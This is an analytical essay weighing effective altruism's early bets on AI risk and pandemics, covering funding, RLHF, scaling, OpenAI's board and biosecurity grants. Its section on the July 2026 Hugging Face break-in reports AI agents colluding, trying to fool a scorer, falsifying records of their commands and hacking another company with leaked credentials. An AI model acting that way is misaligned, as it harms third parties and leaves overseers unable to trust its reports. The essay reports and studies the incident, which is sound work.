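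He admitted that he could not document most of his reasons. They came largely from detailed private conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. The number was hardly contrarian, since the median answer in a survey of prominent AI researchers gave a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs by 2024. Committing senior staff and money because of it was much more unusual.

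In the second essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky was fairly cautious in his claims about the danger. He expected AI to do more good than harm, and thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, partly because he expected people to take precautions. But he thought the stakes were high enough to justify a large bet, and that very few funders were making one.

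### Who paid for the work

The best early figures come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which covers groups that explicitly worked to prevent an existential catastrophe from superintelligent machines. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did nearly all of this work in 2014. Each had a total budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

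The later figures cover individual funders rather than the whole field. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's total grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a figure for 2024, and Manifund reports the funder's own figure for 2025.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by the whole field |
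| 2015 | $3.3 million | Spending by the whole field |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Spending by the whole field, by then more than 50 organisations |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Forecast for the whole field |
| 2024 | $168 million | Commitments by Coefficient Giving to technical safety, security and building up the field |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same commitments a year later |

The early spending figures are rough, especially for companies. Spending also grew faster than research did, because a researcher who left a charity for Google DeepMind cost far more without necessarily getting more done. Even so, one funder committed about 200 times as much in 2025 as the whole field had spent in 2014.

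Musk became a big donor before Open Philanthropy did. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with advanced AI. That was almost six times what the whole field had spent the year before. Karnofsky says in the Open Philanthropy document that he wondered whether the cause had stopped being neglected just as he came to believe in it. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the charity's first round of research grants and commissioned a review of the field. Karnofsky decided a great deal of work still lacked funding. Musk had by then turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

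Surprisingly few donors have joined since. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists much larger donations for 2026 than for 2025, but all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation have been involved for a long time. One of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gets most of its money from Tallinn and gave about $34 million to AI work in 2025 (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*). If AI's importance were enough on its own to attract donors, many more would have joined by now.

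The movement also supplied many of the people. Karnofsky found in 2016 that most of the organisations working on these risks had ties to effective altruism. Campos and Schiff write that the field had no specialised degrees or university programmes, so funders had to back people without the usual credentials. The funders paid for online courses, fellowships and schemes that paired newcomers with experienced researchers.

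Effective altruists deserve no credit for originating the concern about AI. They deserve only some for recognising it, because Yudkowsky's circle had urged them to take it seriously for years while Karnofsky and MacAskill held back. They deserve most of the credit for turning it into a field with salaries, training and steady funding.

### What has come true

The table below separates the claims that made up the bet on AI, and adds an early assumption about how advanced AI would work.

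| Claim | Verdict at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI would advance quickly | Borne out |
| It would matter enormously | Borne out, but open whether it will match the industrial revolution |
| AI systems would pursue goals that nobody intended | Borne out |
| Mainstream experts would come to share the worry | Borne out for many, but not all |
| Advanced AI would follow a formula for its goals that programmers had written | Failed |
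| AI takeover or human extinction is a serious risk | Open |

The people who worried early about AI were, if anything, too cautious in predicting how fast it would advance. In 2012 the Singularity Institute's case, as Karnofsky summarised it, required only "some chance" of AGI within 20 to 100 years. Many experts expected much less. In a remark Karnofsky quoted in 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared working to stop AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Matthews points out that in the summer of 2015 OpenAI did not exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The people who correctly expected rapid progress had to rely on abstract argument and extrapolation.

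It is too early to judge Karnofsky's 10% forecast. By December 2026 AI had not clearly met the criteria in his definition, but the forecast has almost ten years left.

AI already matters a great deal. Matthews puts investment in AI infrastructure at $650–700 billion for 2026. Spending on that scale shows that investors expect a lot from the technology, but they may be wrong about how much it will change ordinary life.

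### The Hugging Face break-in

The best evidence about unintended goals comes from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote out before they acted.

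OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers had accidentally included some impossible tasks, where nobody could exploit the flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages. On 8 July, one of them used the store to set up a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

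Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right answer without doing the task. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not actually set up. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, interfere with the scoring and falsify the records of their own actions.

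On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face, and one had run its own code on the company's servers. About 700 eventually took part. Their main aim was to find clues about how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

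In 2016 Karnofsky described a failure very much like this one. He warned that a system trained with rewards might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward instead of doing the task, and that this behaviour might appear only once the system had become quite sophisticated. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah, Paul Christiano and others, discussed the same problem under the name "reward hacking". These were specific warnings from people close to effective altruism, published ten years before the event, and they deserve more credit than a general fear of powerful machines.

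Other parts of the incident fit the early arguments badly. Bostrom's argument implies that a machine would protect itself, because it cannot reach its goal once it is switched off. Many of these agents instead volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the result. Some also pressed agents that had little budget left into taking part.

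Greenblatt's own summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They aimed most of their trickery at the scorer. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent made the record show one command while it ran another, but the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

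A badly made test would not fully explain the incident, because people often get impossible tasks at work and do not normally break into another company to find out how their boss will assess their work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

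The investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model involved, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators are not complete outsiders to the argument about AI risk either, since Shlegeris founded Redwood and Matthews says Ajeya Cotra came out of the effective altruist milieu. But OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts of the break-in, so the evidence that it happened does not come only from the movement.

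### Wrong about the machine

The early arguments were most wrong about how people would build advanced AI. The Singularity Institute worried about a machine whose goals somebody would have to specify exactly. Nobody specifies a modern language model's goals that way. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text and then reward some kinds of behaviour over others. In the process the model learns a good deal about human values, enough that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could explain why they should not have done it.

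The institute's defenders can fairly reply that, as early as 2013, they argued the danger was a machine that understood what people wanted and did not care. The July incident supports that version of the fear. It offers much less support for the institute's proposed remedy, because even a perfect formula for human values is of little use to developers who cannot install it.

Karnofsky's rival view did not hold up either. The first popular chatbots resembled his tools, since they answered questions and left people to act on the answers. Companies then turned them into agents, because customers preferred having work done for them to getting advice on how to do it. In 2012 Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their competitors. He answered that this called for security measures to stop reckless builders, who would ignore a theory of Friendliness anyway. He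 had also expected programmers to be able to see how a machine reached its conclusions. In the 2016 Open Philanthropy document, he accepted that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, made this extremely hard, and that agents might be easier to build than tools.

The people who worried early about AI also disagreed about how suddenly it would improve. According to Campos and Schiff, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute thought a sharp acceleration was likely at some point, while Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano expected a more gradual rise. Language models have improved in many steps over several years, which so far favours the second group. MIRI could still prove right if progress jumps once AI does most AI research by itself.

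These surprises affected MIRI's own research most. Its main programme, agent foundations, studied mathematical questions about ideal reasoners, such as how a machine should think about itself or about facts it has not yet had time to work out. MIRI hoped to understand such a machine in theory before anyone built one. AI Impacts notes that in 2014 the institute's agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, which was about to dominate the field. At the end of 2016 MIRI was still the largest technical safety group, with seven research fellows.

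In 2020 MIRI announced that a newer and mostly secret line of research had largely failed, and in 2024 it made policy and public persuasion its priority. The timeline in *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) lists this change of course as its only late entry for agent foundations, although researchers still publish papers on the subject. MIRI's leaders had decided that technical research was very unlikely to solve the problem in time, not that they had exaggerated the danger. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

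Karnofsky's refusal to fund the institute in 2012 looks better in this light than his later regrets suggest. He was slow to accept the problem, but he had good reasons to doubt the organisation and its plan. MIRI did leave the field some lasting ideas, including corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. But a donor who had paid for its mathematics in 2010 would have picked an important and neglected problem and an approach that MIRI's own leaders later gave up on.

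### Whether experts were persuaded or informed

In 2023 many leading researchers spoke publicly about AI risk, ending the silence that had misled Karnofsky. Campos and Schiff report that two Turing Award winners were among them: Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google, citing his growing concern. Hundreds of professors and the heads of the top AI companies then signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other experts remain unconvinced, and surveys show that opinions vary widely.

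Critics attribute much of this agreement to money and access. Müller and Spielkamp argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that researchers poll people for personal judgements about the chance of AGI, then treat the results as measurements. They also object that Open Philanthropy has funded much of the research and placed people in politics. One of its technology fellows joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. They add that fear of extinction benefits AI companies because it does not threaten near-term profits and distracts from harms that people already suffer.

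A researcher whose salary comes from a funder worried about AI is not an independent witness, but such funding does not explain why the first converts became worried. Russell took the problem seriously in 2014, when the entire field working on it spent less than $2 million a year. Hinton gave up a job at one of the world's richest companies. Both may have been persuaded by other people's arguments, but that is no reason to think they were wrong. AI also improved enormously between 2014 and 2023, so experts had new evidence as well as new arguments, and we cannot tell from their opinions alone which persuaded them.

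The suspicion also applies to the period before 2014, when many AI researchers avoided the subject because they did not want to look foolish. If social pressure makes today's concern unreliable, the same is true of that earlier indifference, which Karnofsky mistakenly treated as knowledge. It is safer to give more weight to what AI systems do. We don't need a poll to know that OpenAI's agents attacked another company, for example. But there is no such direct evidence about extinction, and Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about subjective probabilities is much harder to answer there.

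### Takeover and extinction

The people who worried about AI early on disagreed so much about how likely the worst outcome was that some of them must have been badly wrong. The Singularity Institute thought that a superintelligent machine would essentially wipe out humanity unless somebody took great care over its goals. In 2016 Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely but worth preventing. We can learn little from the lack of a catastrophe so far, because both expected the danger to come from machines considerably more capable than those of 2026.

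The July break-in gives reasons for both fear and reassurance. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate organised themselves, divided up the work and learned to falsify records of their own actions. Much more capable agents that did this for a larger purpose might be very hard to stop. On the other hand, these agents were pursuing little more than a passing score, and they wrote out their plans where investigators could later read them. Hugging Face also cut off their access to its systems on 13 July, although they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that.

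Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI on a list of questions that left out how training had produced this behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Any estimate of takeover risk depends heavily on both answers.

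## Whether acting on the AI bet reduced the danger

From about 2017, some people who had warned about advanced AI went to work for the companies building it, and the movement's largest funder bought a seat on one company's board. henryaj argues that this brought the danger closer. In this account, the people who feared AI helped make language models useful, showed investors that bigger models would be better, and then founded or strengthened the leading companies, whose success attracted money and rivals.

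### Training from human feedback

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) describes how the work on human feedback began. He first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full time in 2017. Most machine-learning researchers he had talked to thought it was impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He considered testing the idea with simulated judgements, but his manager, Amodei, persuaded him to use real people.

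The method uses people's comparisons of outputs to train a second model to predict which output they would prefer. It then trains the original model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly, so a person does not need to judge every output.

Christiano never thought this simple method would be enough to make advanced AI safe. People cannot judge an action well if they do not understand its consequences, and a model might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He wanted a working version so that researchers could study how it failed and develop better methods.

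Christiano guesses that all his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone did as much for AI as about $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of its success came from human feedback. For comparison, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

They disagree mainly about why ChatGPT was so popular. Christiano thinks a model that simply imitated good conversations would have done about as well. In his view, the public had not noticed how much language models had improved until ChatGPT gave people an easy way to find out. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, disputes this in *What just happened?*. In one of OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger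 that had learned only by imitation. The test probably exaggerates the benefit, because the smaller model had trained to please the same group of raters. Even so, a gap that large is hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim about imitation.

### Bigger models and more companies

The charge is stronger on scaling. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on the first GPT model, and neither built it as a safety project. Amodei then pushed OpenAI to train much larger versions, using 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for GPT-3. He argued that safety researchers needed a model good enough to talk to about human values. Ngo believes that Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China, and that Christiano opposed the push for larger models.

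In January 2020 Amodei and his colleagues published a paper on scaling laws, which showed why the gamble was fairly safe. A model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, was proportional to the computing power used in training raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times as much computing cut the loss by about 11%. This small gain was dependable over a huge range of sizes, so a company could estimate how much better a model would predict text before paying to train it.

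The idea also spread to DeepMind, a rival of OpenAI. According to Ngo, the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI expected it to come from agents that learned in virtual worlds, and the company paid little attention to the first GPT models. That changed after Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's work on human feedback for language models, moved to DeepMind. He helped start its first large language model in 2020 and later led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had doubted that such a simple method would work, but later said that a real chatbot needed it.

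Amodei and six other former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021, and FTX was an early investor. Anthropic's first paper described a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that the company was building a more capable assistant in order to have one to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer.

Anthropic had a version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but did not release it. Ngo credits the company for that but thinks Amodei's racing on OpenAI's behalf did much to create the problem Anthropic says it is solving. henryaj adds that trying to stay ahead of China may simply have started a race, since a Chinese lab has now released a model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's at a fraction of the price.

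Only part of this is attributable to effective altruism. Amodei and Christiano count as effective altruists under any reasonable rule, since both advised Open Philanthropy, and Christiano was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, as Filan (2021) mentions. Radford, Sutskever and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, do not. Ngo is accusing alignment researchers in general, many of whom had looser ties to the movement or none.

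### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a larger partnership. According to Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It was also eight times the size of Open Philanthropy's three-year, $3.75 million grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017).

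Open Philanthropy said it cared more about the partnership than about what OpenAI would do with the money. It expected OpenAI to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within 20 years, with far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment and future policy problems. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy also hoped that close ties to a leading company would make safety research more respectable.

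Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships gave him unusually good information about AI, but they also meant that two of the advisers Open Philanthropy consulted about the grant worked for the organisation that would receive it.

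The $30 million probably did little to speed up AI, because OpenAI had other funders and could have raised more money sooner. Hoffman thought the real benefit was approval, since the grant associated a leading funder of AI safety with OpenAI's plans.

Karnofsky's board seat gave him considerable formal power at OpenAI. When Elon Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI listed only four remaining directors, including Karnofsky. He resigned in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board at about the same time. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, infers that Karnofsky chose her as his replacement. OpenAI (2021) presented her as an expert on AI policy and strategy.

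The board used its power on 17 November 2023, when Toner, Tasha McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo dismissed Altman. They told the public only that he had not been consistently candid. In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it an inaccurate picture of the company's safety processes. She, McCauley and Sutskever testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report Toner's testimony that the cause was a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single thing. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman denied at the trial that he was dishonest.

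OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a company, so its directors did not answer to investors and could legally dismiss the chief executive. But they could not make employees work for his successor. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

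Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that she worried the new directors had less experience with safety. The Mendocino Voice reported that in 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team and the team responsible for keeping far more capable AI under human control.

Toner and McCauley distrusted Altman while most of his staff and investors supported him, and some of the people who worked most closely with him shared their doubts. The episode therefore does not fit the view that effective altruists are simply bad judges of people. Toner and McCauley misjudged the institution. They expected the board's formal power to dismiss Altman to matter more than the loyalty of the staff, who also owned valuable shares, and they gave the staff almost no reason to take their side.

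### What the early start bought

Defenders can point to real achievements, but they need to show that effective altruists helped bring them about and that these achievements made AI safer. The evidence for the first claim is generally better.

| Achievement | Evidence that effective altruists contributed | Evidence that it made AI safer |
|---|---|---|
| A trained research field | Strong: they funded much of the early training and many of the salaries | Mixed, because many researchers joined companies that build AI |
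| Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) | Moderate: one early member of the milieu was central, but companies employed him | Weak so far |
| Independent evaluation bodies | Strong: people from the movement founded or staffed the main ones | Moderate: they have found serious failures |
| Government institutes | Moderate for their staff, weak for their creation | Little public evidence |
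| Company safety policies | Moderate: Anthropic was an early adopter | Weak, because companies enforce their own rules |

Matthews credits Chris Olah with more or less founding mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the calculations a network has learned. Even Ngo, who thinks the label "alignment research" has lost most of its meaning, admires Olah's early work at Anthropic. Interpretability might one day reveal that a model is hiding its intentions, but in the 2026 Hugging Face investigation, METR's researchers relied instead on what the agents had written.

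That investigation is the best evidence that evaluation bodies help. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Without METR and Redwood, the public would have had to rely on the companies' own accounts. But METR's researchers needed OpenAI's permission to investigate, and OpenAI limited what they could examine and publish.

The movement has also supplied governments with experts. Christiano worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's institute for testing AI, under two administrations, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Irving went to its British counterpart. He has since said that safety work inside companies makes AI safer but also speeds up progress. He thinks this tradeoff is often worth it, but living with it made him uneasy.

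The existence of these institutes is much harder to credit to effective altruists, because governments set them up in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI hard to ignore. Critics who blame the movement for ChatGPT should therefore also give it some credit for the alarm that followed.

Company safety policies are commitments to test models and take precautions before releasing them. At the OpenAI trial, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. If that is true, OpenAI's chief executive bypassed its safety process, which shows how weak such policies can be.

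### Whether it would have happened anyway

Large language models would almost certainly have arrived eventually. Researchers at Google invented the transformer without the movement's help, and computing kept getting cheaper. Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI could have produced these models when it did. Ngo disagrees, because he thinks cheaper computing would have let others build them.

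Human feedback would probably have arrived too. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was an expert in reinforcement learning, and Christiano expects that he would have developed it or something equally good. But the delay could have been several years. In 2019 few people were trying to build very large language models. DeepMind had the money and talent but was mostly working on other things, and many of OpenAI's own researchers doubted that Amodei's plan would work. Google trained PaLM, a larger model than GPT-3, before ChatGPT came out. But it announced PaLM nearly two years after GPT-3, so we cannot tell whether Google would have built it without OpenAI's example.

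The people who might have done the work instead were often part of the same circle. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If three people push a stalled car that two could move, the car will still move if one of them stops, but not if all three do. Similarly, safety researchers at different companies could each have made almost no difference alone but a large one together. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano and others, says it is dangerous to argue that pushing AI forward matters little if others will soon do the same work.

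People also disagree about how much a delay would have helped. Christiano thinks that if researchers had held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up, which would have made progress more abrupt. He also expects most useful safety research to happen when AI is close to being dangerous, so he thinks extra years before then would help less.

Ngo replies that this only works if something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits how fast AI can advance later. Yet people worried about AI have found reasons to speed up research, investment and chip production too. Companies have also raised far more money for hardware than that argument assumed. Investment in AI accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Ngo's argument is stronger, though he does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

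Amodei's push for scale probably mattered more than human feedback, because he had to overcome doubt and commit most of a scarce resource to scaling. Google's and DeepMind's budgets and plans from before GPT-3 could show how much they meant to spend on language models. They would not show how soon the companies' leaders would have changed their minds, which determines whether the delay would have been months or several years.

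### Christiano's return to OpenAI

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's directors. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he will also sit on its safety committee. That committee has formal authority to halt a model's release, but much of the danger may come before release, while OpenAI is training the model and using it internally.

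In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimates the risk that people will catastrophically and permanently lose control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make this risk acceptable, but he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it acted well.

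Another former OpenAI researcher left an online group for AI safety researchers in protest, arguing that ties to OpenAI had led both Christiano and the researcher to act with less integrity. Other critics asked whether Christiano would speak out if the company misbehaved, since he had signed its non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021 and had not said so publicly. He and his critics largely agree that AI could soon escape human control, but they disagree about whether a worried expert should sit on the board of a company building it.

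Predicting what AI will do gives little help in judging whether a particular action will reduce the danger. Open Philanthropy's 2017 forecast that OpenAI could become extraordinarily important was excellent, and few other donors would have made it. But its plan for using that forecast depended on whether a few directors could restrain a chief executive whom investors and employees wanted to keep. Judging that required an understanding of corporate power, which people did not gain by recognizing early that AI would matter.

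## Pandemics: early funding, COVID-19 and the engineered threat that has not yet been tested

Effective altruists made two claims about pandemics before COVID-19, and they deserve different amounts of credit for each. The first was that governments were badly unprepared for a severe outbreak. Public health experts had said so for years, and Bill Gates told a huge audience in a 2015 talk. The second was that an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation and was a far bigger danger than any pandemic likely to arise naturally. Hardly anyone in public health worked on that possibility, and COVID-19 did not test the claim.

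### The odds of an engineered catastrophe

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford and asked participants to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answers. The figures below are for the single biggest pandemic of each kind.

| Outcome before 2100 | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic |
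|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million dead | 60% | 30% |
| At least 1 billion dead | 5% | 10% |
| Human extinction | 0.05% | 2% |

The participants thought a natural pathogen was more likely than an engineered one to kill a million people, but that an engineered one was 40 times more likely to kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend treating the numbers with caution. The survey was informal, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably also worry about them more than most people do.

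COVID-19 killed more than a million people within a year, so the outcome that the participants gave a 60% chance may already have happened. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory accident. Some versions of the laboratory theory involve a modified virus, but even if one of them is right, COVID-19 was much too mild to show whether an engineered pathogen could end civilisation.

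Toby Ord estimated an even wider gap between the two dangers in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, the only outcome the survey covered. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that he was aiming only for the right order of magnitude.

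Human history gives some support to the low estimate for natural pandemics. Our species has existed for at least 2,000 centuries. If natural pandemics had a 1% chance of wiping it out each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be about 82%. Crowded cities and air travel make the distant past a less reliable guide, but they would have to raise the risk enormously to bring it near 1 in 30.

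Nobody can do the same calculation for engineered pandemics because the technology is too new, so the worry rests on the inside view. Evolution does not favour a pathogen that kills all its hosts, but a person might want one that did, and biotechnology keeps getting cheaper and easier to use. This is a good reason to think that engineered pandemics could be worse than natural ones, but it does not support a particular number.

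*Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, part of a series that criticises such estimates, argues that Ord doesn't adequately support either of his figures. It also points out that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had studied the same question, made many estimates that were orders of magnitude lower, and it finds those poorly supported too.

The objection is fair, but weak support for 1 in 30 is not evidence that the risk is close to zero. A 1 in 3,000 chance of killing eight billion people means an expected 2.7 million deaths, so a funder could think Ord's estimate was a hundred times too high and still want to spend much more on the problem. The exact number matters more when the funder has to choose between biosecurity, AI and malaria.

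### Grants and exercises before COVID-19

Open Philanthropy responded mainly by funding established experts. Its largest biosecurity grants before 2020 went to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American think tank founded in 1998. Open Philanthropy gave the center $2.7 million in October 2016 for a programme that trains future leaders in biosecurity, $16 million over three years in January 2017, and about $20.2 million over three years in September 2019. Good Ventures' *CHS* lists the last grant at $19.5 million. With the higher figure, the three grants total almost $39 million. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

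Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains the $16 million grant. The funder saw little recent work on global biological catastrophes and little policy research independent of government. It expected the grant to raise the center's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million, so that senior staff could spend less time seeking government contracts and speak more frankly.

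The center planned to spend only about a third of its money and staff time on global catastrophes, and the rest on ordinary preparedness, such as disease surveillance and distributing medicines. Open Philanthropy accepted this because the same systems would help in both cases, though it admitted that the center cared less than it did about the very worst outcomes. The funding was sensible, but it was not very contrarian, because most of it supported a view that plenty of experts already held.

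Nor did the grants depend on Ord's number. Snyder-Beattie, many of whose own estimates were far lower, investigated Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant.

Open Philanthropy also paid for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's two best-known exercises of the period. One of them, *Clade X*, was held in Washington on 15 May 2018 and simulated a series of National Security Council meetings during a pandemic. Former officials and politicians played ten government leaders, and a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) played the head of the CDC.

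The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held *Event 201*, a pandemic simulation, in New York on 18 October 2019. The center credits Open Philanthropy with the funding, though people often associate the event with Bill Gates, whose foundation co-hosted it with the center and the World Economic Forum. Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health, including the head of China's disease control agency, spent three and a half hours managing an imaginary pandemic. The name refers to the roughly 200 epidemics that occur each year, any of which might become a major pandemic.

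The imaginary disease was a new coronavirus, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2019 CHS Annual Report*, and the first reports from Wuhan came about ten weeks later. The timing was a coincidence, but choosing a coronavirus showed good, if ordinary, judgement, since SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause dangerous outbreaks. In the same year the center wrote a report on readiness for a severe respiratory pandemic for the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international watchdog. Open Philanthropy had picked people who understood the danger well, but it is much harder to find a decision in 2020 that went better because of either exercise.

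### The index that ranked the United States first

In October 2019 the center, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It uses 140 questions in six categories to score 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average country scored slightly over 40 out of 100. Open Philanthropy, the Gates Foundation and the Robertson Foundation funded the index, according to *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota.

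The United States came first in the GHS Index with 83.5, and then had one of the worst early epidemics of any rich country. GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* (2020) defended the score by pointing out that the index's main finding was that no country was fully prepared. That was true, but it is hard to imagine a pandemic that would have refuted it. A country can also have excellent laboratories and leaders who ignore their results. If an index cannot account for that, governments should not treat a high score as reassurance.

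In the first statistical tests, countries rated as better prepared tended to report more COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a weak positive correlation (r = 0.31). Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and Britain for longer. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (r = 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (r = −0.55).

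Part of the puzzle is that well-prepared countries are usually rich. They count their dead more completely, and they have more old people, who were far more likely to die of COVID-19. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for these two differences one at a time, while holding national income constant. For each 10% increase in the preparedness index, reported deaths in the first 300 days were 3% higher. Deaths were 7% lower after a correction for missing data, and 10% lower after a further correction for age. Only the last result came close to statistical significance.

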